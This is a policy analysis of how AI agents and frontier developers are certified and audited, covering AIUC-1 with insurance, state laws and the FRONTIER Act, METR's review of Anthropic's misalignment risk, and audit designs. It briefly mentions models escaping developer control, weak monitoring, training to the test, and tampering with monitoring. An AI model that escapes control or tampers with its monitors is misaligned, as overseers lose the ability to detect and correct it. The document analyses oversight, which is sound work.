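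Insurance fixes a weakness in the reputation argument. An ordinary certifier suffers for a false pass only if somebody exposes it and customers care, but an insurer pays when the agent causes a covered loss, even if nobody blames the certificate. Claims may also arrive within months, whereas the fraud at PIP went undiscovered for more than seven years.

How strongly this deters AIUC depends on how much of each loss it bears. Suppose Tessel's agent is error-prone, with a 10% chance of causing a £500,000 claim in the coming year, an expected loss of £50,000. If AIUC certifies the agent, it earns a £20,000 fee and Tessel pays a £20,000 insurance premium.

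| Who carries the risk | AIUC's expected gain from certifying the agent |
|---|---|
| AIUC keeps the whole premium and pays every claim | −£10,000 |
| Other insurers take 90% of the premium and the claims | +£17,000 |
| Tessel buys no insurance | +£20,000 |

AIUC's founders argue that losses on certified agents would fall directly on the company, according to Zeltser. But TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with an AIUC founder, says that traditional insurers back the policies. Both can be true if AIUC keeps a share of the risk, and the size of that share matters more than the existence of insurance. Insurers that carry most of the losses and earn no certification fees have a better reason to demand strict tests, provided they can see the results and refuse to insure.

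Even an insurer that bears every loss can cover unsafe agents, as long as it knows how risky they are and charges enough. Tessel's careless agent would be profitable to insure at a premium of £60,000. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a good reason to measure risk accurately, but a weaker reason to set a high pass mark.

It also gives AIUC no financial reason to care about harms that the policy doesn't cover. TBPN Digest reports that the first policy, for the voice AI company ElevenLabs, covers financial losses from an agent's false statements and data leaks. A borrower whom Tessel's agent quietly steers towards a worse loan may never make a claim. Customers are even less likely to insure against the harms in the standard's "society" area, which includes misuse for cyberattacks.

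However, AIUC also benefits from every new client, since a standard becomes more valuable as more customers recognise it. As a young company that needs to grow, it may care more about issuing certificates now than about insurance claims later. I expect insurance to make AIUC stricter than a certifier that earns only fees, but mainly about insured losses, and only if it bears a substantial share of them.

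### The accountants join in

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2 reports, announced a joint offering with AIUC. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The combination makes sense for Tessel's bank because SOC 2 covers how Tessel protects data and AIUC-1 covers what the agent might do with it.

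It is doubtful that AIUC's testing is independent. The partnership with the AICPA links AIUC to a respected name, but doesn't by itself stop AIUC from testing agents it has helped fix. It would do more good if the AICPA or another outside body took over accrediting AIUC-1 auditors.

The offering also arrived months after the AICPA had warned about copied SOC 2 reports. If customers come to demand the combined report as routinely as SOC 2, many suppliers will again want it quickly and cheaply. AIUC's tests should make copying harder because an agent has to respond to them, but the policies and procedures around the agent are as easy to copy as before.

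### What companies announce and what they hold

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, according to CEPA. Public descriptions of AI certificates are often broader than what the certificates cover.

| Who | Public wording | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Google and Microsoft | The company has ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Parts of its AI operations |
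| OpenAI and Anthropic | The company has ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How it manages AI risks, not how accurate or safe its models are |
| BSI, about clients it certifies to ISO/IEC 42001 | Their AI systems are "developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically" | A management system, within a stated scope |
| KPMG | It is the first Big Four accounting firm to achieve AIUC-1 certification | One platform, aIQ Capture |

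KPMG's announcement names the platform, so a careful reader isn't deceived. But a bank that remembers only the headline could assume the certificate covers whichever KPMG agent it is about to use. A buyer considering any of these companies can usefully ask who issued the certificate, who accredited the issuer, when the certificate expires and whether its scope includes the product on offer.

Sellers of certificates can describe them less carefully than holders do. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page, says the certificate helps show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Whether that is true depends on how a customer will use the agent, so no test of the agent alone can establish it. An agent that is reliable enough to answer questions about opening hours may be far too unreliable to approve loans.

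Many announcements also claim a first:

- Fieldguide (2026) was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work with AIUC-1 certification.
- BlackLine was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to get it, Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported in November.
- Accelleo, a defence supplier, became "one of the first in its field" with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026). BSI had issued the certificate.

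Nearly any company can be the first certified in its category if the category is narrow enough. These companies evidently expect the certificate to help sales, but press releases can't show whether it is only a marketing label.

### Shopping for an auditor or a scope

A company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can try another certifier, but it can't do the same with AIUC-1's technical tests, because AIUC runs them all. Companies can choose from a growing number of AIUC-1 auditors. BSI now audits for AIUC-1 as well, and Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced its accreditation in November. But the auditors handle documents and procedures, so a lenient one couldn't turn a failed technical test into a pass.

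An auditor's leniency matters most for controls that a company can meet with documentation alone. Zeltser warns that these include some of the safety and society controls. An auditor who wants the client back next year might accept a thin plan for handling misuse, and no simulated attack would reveal her leniency.

Scope is easier to shop for. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore choose what to call an agent and which of their agents to have certified. Tessel might have one agent that explains loans and another that can change payment dates. It could have only the first certified and put the certificate on its home page, though the second can do more damage. ISO/IEC 42006 is somewhat stricter. It requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so Tessel couldn't leave out the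 risky half of one system, though it could still leave out the other system altogether.

Speed is also a selling point. When Schellman became the first AIUC-1 auditor, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in Schellman's announcement that combining the two firms' work made the process "faster and more efficient". A timeline of four to eight weeks isn't suspicious in itself, and is far longer than the few days that Delve promised. But ISO's rules forbid certifiers to suggest that certification is faster with a particular consultancy. AIUC does some of a consultant's work, so a similar rule for AIUC-1 would probably have prohibited Dattani's statement.

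### Whom buyers trust

Companies choosing a certifier may care more about whom their customers trust than about who tests best. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch ran an online experiment on which AI certifiers consumers would approve of in four areas of decision-making. Consumers approved of the government most, and seemed to prefer non-profit certifiers to for-profit ones. The 16 academic papers that Blösser and Weihrauch reviewed didn't agree on who should certify AI, though many also favoured a role for government.

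Despite this preference for non-profits, a venture-backed start-up and private audit firms do much of the certification work. This may matter less than it seems, because most buyers are businesses, and a bank's security team may judge certifiers differently from a consumer. Approval of a certifier is also a poor guide to its quality. TRUSTe was still a non-profit when Edelman found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than other sites. A certifier could also win approval by adding a respected non-profit partner without changing its tests.

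The experiment measured approval of certifiers rather than purchases, so it doesn't show whether buyers pay more for a certified agent or notice what the certificate leaves out. In a BSI survey, 26% of business leaders say their organisation is taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but BSI is itself a certifier, and a company can follow a standard without buying a certificate.

### Evidence that would settle it

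There doesn't appear to be any outcome study of either certificate, whether comparing certified companies or agents with similar uncertified ones or following them from before certification to after it. This is partly because the certificates are new. AIUC-1 got its first outside auditor, Schellman, in February 2026, so even the earliest agents Schellman audited have less than a year of results. Studies of older ISO standards suggest that the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 will depend heavily on how seriously each company takes it.

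If 5% of uncertified agents cause a serious loss each year and certification halves that rate, a good study would need about 900 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to allow for selection, meaning existing differences between the agents that get certified and those that don't.

Outsiders should be able to find certified agents, because the Cloud Security Alliance lets companies in its public registry display an AIUC-1 trustmark. They could then compare the companies that display the mark with the others in the registry, as Edelman did with TRUSTe's members. The comparison would be imperfect, because a company can be certified without displaying the mark, and the Alliance helped develop the standard it now promotes.

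Insurance claims could provide better evidence, but AINews reports that an agent needs AIUC-1 certification to be eligible for the insurance, so the insurers will have no claims from uncertified agents to compare. They could still check whether agents that barely passed the tests cause more losses than agents that passed easily. If they do, the tests measure something real, and the insurers will know where the pass mark ought to be. If they don't, the bank learns very little from thousands of simulated attacks. AIUC and its insurers are in the best position to find out, and publishing the answer would do more for the certificate's credibility than adding another client that is first in its field.

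## Independent verification of frontier AI developers in the United States

Customers' demand for certificates can't protect everyone put at risk by frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Customers such as banks can refuse to buy an uncertified AI agent, but nobody can opt out of a cyberattack that a powerful model carries out on its own. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, California set up a system for approving AI auditors, and members of Congress introduced a bill that combines the two approaches. All three measures let developers choose their auditors.

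### Private regulators with public goals

Much of the thinking behind these measures comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that the government require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which would compete for their business. The government would oversee the private regulators and authorise them to set requirements for their clients and fine them. In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), each private regulator would also need a licence, which it would keep only by showing that its methods achieve outcomes the government has set.

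Fathom, an American non-profit, turned this idea into the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or approves to verify AI developers or systems. In the model in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes and licensed IVOs compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity", whereas Hadfield and Clark would make participation compulsory. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from AI companies.

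The main argument for such a market is expertise. New York City's enforcement agency admitted it was no expert in AI, and it only had to oversee audits of simple selection rates. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is much harder, and private verifiers can usually hire specialists faster than a government agency can. They can also try different methods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, argues that competition among private bodies would help society discover new ways to govern, especially if AI agents let small teams do far more work. Because developers pay the verifiers, the system also doesn't need a large public budget.

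### Choosing the referee

Fathom says that nobody can trust industry to "grade its own homework". Under the IVO model, though, a developer would still choose its verifier and could look for the one with the easiest test.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* argues that private regulators wouldn't compete on quality, because each would have to achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep its licence. They would have to win clients in other ways, such as by charging less. This could work well for outcomes a government can measure, such as factory smoke.

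Renewing a verifier's licence based on its clients' safety record works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict verifier keeps each client's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.2% a year, while a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. Over five years with six developers, the chance of no catastrophe would be 94% under the strict verifier and still 74% under the lenient one. The government would probably see a clean record either way and renew the licence.

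Europe's medical-device system had most of the same features: public requirements, government-approved private assessors and manufacturers free to choose among them. Undercover reporters still found two assessors willing to provisionally approve a toxic hip. To do better, a government would need evidence before a disaster, such as reports of near misses or repeat tests of the same models.

### Illinois: an audit without a licence

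California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large AI developers when the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one of the ways the Act specifies, such as through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

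The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements. Since the developer writes the framework, the audit has the same weakness as an ISO certificate. If a developer promises to spend one week testing each model for dangerous knowledge, the auditor can confirm that it did so, but the law doesn't require her to judge whether a week is enough.

Several of the law's rules would have helped in earlier cases:

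- **The developer can't tie the fee to the result.** At least one Czech notified body reportedly charged a success fee.
- **The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it.** New York employers could pay for a bias audit and then hide it.
- **The lead auditor must sign the report, which also lists everyone who worked on it.** An auditor who expects to leave her firm soon still has her own name to protect.
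- **The auditor can see unredacted documents.** The developer may, however, make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes.

The law leaves some gaps. The developer can redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security, and the state gets only the redacted version. The law also doesn't address unfinished audits, so a developer that expects a bad report could end the contract before the auditor delivers it and hire someone else. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't clearly stop the auditor from selling advice to the developer. Auditors need "demonstrated competence" but no license, and in practice the developer is the first to judge their competence.

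### California: approval without an audit

Under the original version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Later versions dropped that presumption and proposed a state AI safety commission instead. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the January 2026 version.

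The commission was also dropped, but a much-reduced bill became law on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating auditors as IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge its client market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system a voluntary framework.

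A companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law. From January 2029, these auditors must register with the state. The law forbids them from judging a system or process they largely designed (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Their audit report must disclose gaps in the evidence or access they had, so a reader can learn what the developer withheld. But auditors only have to give the report to the client, and neither California law requires the client to publish it.

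AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards are detailed, and using them avoids duplication. But they also apply to SOC 2 reports, and the leaked Delve drafts suggest that they don't always prevent careless work.

Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones.

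### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would require both the audit and the licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill and its independent audits.

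The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO).

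An IVO has a harder question to answer than an auditor. It must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model is then acceptable if the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%. One honest IVO might estimate the chance at 3% and another at 7%, and no available test could show which was right. A developer that knew their methods would hire the first. This kind of shopping for a certifier would be hard to stop because neither IVO has done anything wrong.

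A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

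That exception is well designed because it makes reporting faults the safest course for an IVO, whereas an ordinary certifier risks losing a client by doing so. The bill protects only IVOs that also recommend adequate fixes, which discourages them from burying important weaknesses in a list of every conceivable one. The threat of revocation may still be weak, because an Under Secretary might hesitate to close an IVO that serves two of the country's largest developers and leave both without the verifier the law requires.

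The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists further safeguards. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. Developers would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the audit or verification rules, and up to $10 million for violating an emergency order to restrict a model. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

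The bill would also override state laws on auditing frontier developers, including the one in Illinois. Some developers could then face no audit requirement at all. For example, a developer with $600 million of revenue last year and $900 million of AI spending over three years would need an audit under the Illinois law but not under the federal bill. A start-up with little revenue and $2 billion of spending might need an audit only under the federal bill.

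| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an assessor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes: an auditor for large developers, and an IVO as well for very large ones |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who approves the assessor? | Nobody | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs, but not auditors |
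| Which conflicts does it bar? | Financial interests in each other, and fees that depend on the result | Auditing one's own work, interests that impair independence, and result-based fees for IVOs | Financial interests between developer and auditor, and IVOs that depend on the AI industry |
| Who sees the findings? | The public and the state, with redactions | The client | The public sees a redacted audit report, and the Commerce Department gets the IVO's assessments |
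| What does the developer gain? | Compliance with the law | Evidence it can use in court | Compliance, and freedom from state audit laws |

The federal bill's ban on dependence will be hard to apply. An IVO whose income comes from AI developers' fees depends financially on the AI industry, even if it owns no shares in its clients. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much of that income is too much, a question that accreditation rules leave open for ordinary certifiers.

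### How a legal shield raises the value of a pass

Under the original SB 813, a certificate could have helped a developer defend itself in court by giving it a presumption of reasonable care. For example, if a developer had a 2% chance each year of facing a $5 billion lawsuit, and the presumption cut the victims' chance of winning from 60% to 30%, the certificate would save the developer an average of $30 million a year.

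An IVO that makes $10 million a year, has a discount factor of 0.9 and faces a 5% chance of discovery would refuse offers of up to $4.5 million for a false pass. A developer could offer several times that and still gain from the deal. The offer could be a large contract for other work instead of cash.

The shield is also worth most to careless developers. A careless company with a 10% yearly chance of the same lawsuit would save $150 million. The reputation gained from an ordinary certificate might be worth about as much to either company, but the shield's value is proportional to the harm a developer expects to cause.

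Lawsuits can also expose a false pass, because courts can make companies hand over internal documents. If the shield discouraged enough victims from suing to lower the chance of discovery from 5% to 3%, the largest sum the IVO would refuse would fall from $4.5 million to $2.7 million. Victims could still try to rebut the presumption, but the developer and its verifier would hold most of the evidence needed to do so.

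A legal shield would give AI developers a reason to accept outside verification, and a voluntary scheme can't protect anyone if no developer joins. Companies have been slow to buy GDPR certificates, probably in part because the legal reward is so weak. But it would be safer to add a shield only after a government had a way to check the verifiers' work.

California's final law gives developers much less protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone audited the system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Oddly, this clause refers to whether an audit took place, not how well the developer did. A developer might therefore benefit somewhat from any audit that followed the state's standards, though a court could presumably ask what the auditor found. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no liability shield.

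### A handful of clients

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the act focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This narrow focus keeps the burden on smaller companies low, but it is bad for verifiers' independence.

Under the earlier reputation model, an IVO whose false passes have a 5% chance of being discovered can ignore a client's threat to leave only if it has at least 20 equally valuable clients. If six very large developers instead divided their business equally among three IVOs, each developer would supply half of its IVO's profit, and the IVO could ignore such a threat only if the chance of discovery were at least 50%.

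More competition makes this worse, because with six IVOs each would have a single client. With only one IVO, no client could threaten to leave, but the IVO could become slow or careless, as Barnett warned about monopolies. A better solution might be to license firms that do most of their business in other industries. If an IVO earned 90% of its profit from auditing banks and hospitals, two developers would each supply only 5%. But such a firm may know less about frontier models than a specialist does.

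Individual auditors may also depend on frontier AI developers, which are among the best-paying employers for people with their skills. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor can therefore apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, which gives her a reason to be lenient while conducting it.

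### An accord that leaves auditors undefined

The White House and some of the largest AI companies took a different approach in an accord released on 29 September 2026. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitments with assessments of very different quality.

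Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, as the article discloses. Desai calls the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC a promising step, and Schellman was the first outside auditor for AIUC-1. Some of Desai's proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, would favour established firms like Schellman over new ones.

A second critic, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, has a similar interest. He argued that the accord needs rules for auditors. The summary of his commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), says openly that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't".

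Both critics are right about the gap, whatever their motives. Under the accord, a company that wanted an easy assessment could hire a firm that had helped design its controls and agree with that firm on a narrow scope. Even New York City's loose law on hiring software bars auditors who helped develop the software. But stricter qualifications would keep out incompetent auditors more than captured ones, since a well-qualified firm can also fear losing a large client.

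### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done work similar to an IVO's. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (the possibility that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

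METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, and these led it to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving outside reviewers access to confidential material.

METR published a second assessment on 5 November, using Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

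That reason is plausible, and Illinois would probably accept something like it under its exceptions for trade secrets and public safety. But readers then have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check it. A back-check would require a second reviewer with the same access.

Unlike most certifiers, METR didn't depend on audit fees. Donations have been its main source of money, and as of 2025 it said that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still needs developers to grant it access. Anthropic could refuse another review after an unwelcome one, much as a client can leave a strict certifier. METR criticised Anthropic anyway, so dependence on access evidently doesn't rule out frank findings. But reviews of one company can't show how often that dependence softens findings, and a developer with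 more to hide might never have invited METR to review it.

The October review also showed that independence isn't enough, because METR wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher level of risk. The CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules rely on methods that "do not yet exist".

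The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless require the Under Secretary to find that "every element" of an IVO's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk. The Under Secretary might therefore reject an applicant as frank as METR about the limits of its methods and license one that exaggerated what its methods could detect. The Under Secretary could reduce this danger by hiding known faults in a test model and licensing only the applicants that found them.

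## Ways to make certifiers less dependent on their clients

An assessor that can find hidden faults still needs a reason to report them. Under the honesty condition described earlier, a government can provide one by reducing what the assessor gains from a false pass, making the false pass more likely to be discovered, or increasing what the assessor loses when it is. Most proposals for AI start with one of these changes but also need at least one of the others.

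### Who chooses and who pays

If a public body picks Tessel's certifier, Tessel can't reward leniency with next year's contract. Random assignment was part of the package that cut false passes in Gujarat by about 80%, though its separate effect is unknown. A randomly assigned auditor may know less about the product than the one Tessel would have hired. If officials instead choose each auditor themselves, developers can lobby them for a lenient one. A random draw from a published list prevents that, but developers can still lobby over which firms get on the list.

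Assignment works better if the client doesn't pay the assessor directly, since a client that pays can also pay late or dispute the bill. Developers can instead pay into a pooled fund that pays auditors a fixed amount. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a version in which an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool money. A central fund also paid Gujarat's auditors, but again only as part of the package. A pool should cost little to run, but if it is voluntary, developers can easily threaten to leave. If six developers contribute equally, each can remove a sixth of the fund's income by leaving.

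Rotation stops an auditor from growing too comfortable with a client. The evidence for it is modest, with returning factory inspectors reporting 4% fewer violations than inspectors new to the factory. Each new auditor must spend time learning what the last one knew, but may also notice what the last one missed. If only two firms are qualified, a three-year rotation brings the first one back in year seven, so each firm has a reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes in the hope that the other will do the same.

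### When the government should do the work

A public assessor doesn't need fees from its clients. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, to see when governments do the work themselves. The regimes included those for aircraft, radio devices, company accounts, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The paper divided each audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging it.

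Public bodies did more of all three jobs in industries with few companies, and when the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could get badly hurt. In aviation, the government is heavily involved at every stage. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only judges the auditors.

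By these criteria, a private firm can audit Tessel's loan program, because anyone can test it cheaply and it contains few dangerous secrets. Frontier developers are at the opposite extreme on every criterion. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need privileged access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could still audit a developer's management and security, and run "black-box" tests, which use only the model's answers.

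The comparison shows what governments do, but it doesn't show which arrangement catches more faults. France's medicines agency failed for years to discover the fraud at PIP, even though nobody was paying it to be lenient. Still, the criteria are sensible, because a private auditor's mistakes matter most where outsiders bear the harm and can't check the work.

Cost is the main obstacle to using public assessors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart has much less. Public assessors can also come under political pressure, or hope for a job at a company they assess.

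Some public testing is already cheap. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, launched a platform that grades models on data their developers haven't seen. This makes it harder to train a model to the test. But these are black-box tests, which Stein and colleagues would leave mostly to private firms, and participation is voluntary. NIST warned that early results might not predict performance in other uses and didn't amount to government approval, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

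### A clearinghouse to assign the audits

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) proposes combining assignment with pooled fees. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opt in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would use the money to fund the auditors and help new firms enter the market. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign one of the accredited firms.

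This would remove the auditor's main reason to please the developer. Small firms would also find it easier to give a harsh verdict, because their next job would come from the clearinghouse.

Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and exposed them to more partisan influence. That is a reason to give technical work to private auditors, but also to worry about the clearinghouse. An administration that wanted to help or punish a developer could pressure whoever assigns its auditor. A random draw that outsiders can verify would make this much harder, because no official would choose the auditor.

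The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness, because a developer with something to hide can stay out and one that draws a strict auditor can leave. Congress could make membership compulsory, or make something valuable depend on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. That would give developers who want those contracts a financial reason to stay, but it wouldn't affect those who sell nothing to the government.

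### Making false passes easier to find

Changing who pays does little to stop a lazy auditor. The designs below make it more likely that somebody notices.

| Design | Evidence | Cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-checks of a random sample of the tests | Part of the package that worked in Gujarat | The repeated tests, and access for another team | Change the model between the two tests |
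| Planted faults: the overseer hides a known fault and sees who reports it | Two notified bodies provisionally approved the reporters' toxic hip | Building faults that look real | Learn what planted faults look like |
| Unannounced visits | PIP hid its gel during announced visits, but surprise factory inspections found no clear difference | Disruption for the company | Delay the assessors at the door |
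| A public register of every audit, including refusals and withdrawals | New York employers hid bad audits when they could | Little money, but a mistaken refusal can hurt an honest company | Sound out assessors before applying |
| Whistleblower channels that lead straight to the overseer | An anonymous email exposed Delve's drafts, though the sender may not have been an employee | Investigating false reports | Tell as few employees as possible |

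Planted faults are particularly useful in AI certification. When two assessors disagree about whether a model is dangerous, there may be no way to tell which is right, but an overseer that planted a fault knows it is there. If the overseer hides ten faults and requires assessors to find at least seven, an assessor that finds 80% of such faults on average will pass about 88% of the time, and one that finds 40% will pass about 5% of the time.

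If auditors know they are being tested, the result shows whether they can find a fault, but not whether they would report it if the client were paying them. To test whether they would report it, the overseer has to plant a fault in a real audit without telling them. This requires the developer's help, and the developer might warn the auditors. Planted faults also resemble dangers that somebody has already imagined, so a good score is weaker evidence that auditors would find new ones.

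A register works best if it records each audit when the parties sign the contract. That would close the gap the Illinois law leaves for unfinished audits.

Most of these checks let more people see a developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different teams see different parts of the information. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried software from OpenMined, a non-profit, that runs tests inside secure hardware to protect both sides' information, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use. This might one day protect secrets during automated tests, but an auditor who needs to know why managers ignored a warning still has to read their messages.

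Developers can also use confidentiality as an excuse to deny auditors access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to count a refusal against a company if it has no good reason, as financial auditors can. This would cost almost nothing and make secrecy a less attractive way to avoid a bad finding.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI published in January 2026 with dozens of outside contributors, proposes that every audit state how much confidence it deserves.

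| Level | What the auditor gets | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, without access to its inner workings | $300,000–$600,000 | Anything the company conceals |
| 2. Moderate | Months with one or more systems, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, or a long-running cover-up |
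| 3. High | Years of full access and monitoring, with the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, down to the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues called the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and a move to level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible, but they thought both might be possible in 2027 with enough investment.

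The levels address a problem that an ordinary pass hides, which is that an auditor can correctly find a developer's best-known model well protected without ever seeing a more dangerous one that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the company changes something important. The company could still describe a large change as a small one, so someone other than the company has to monitor what it releases.

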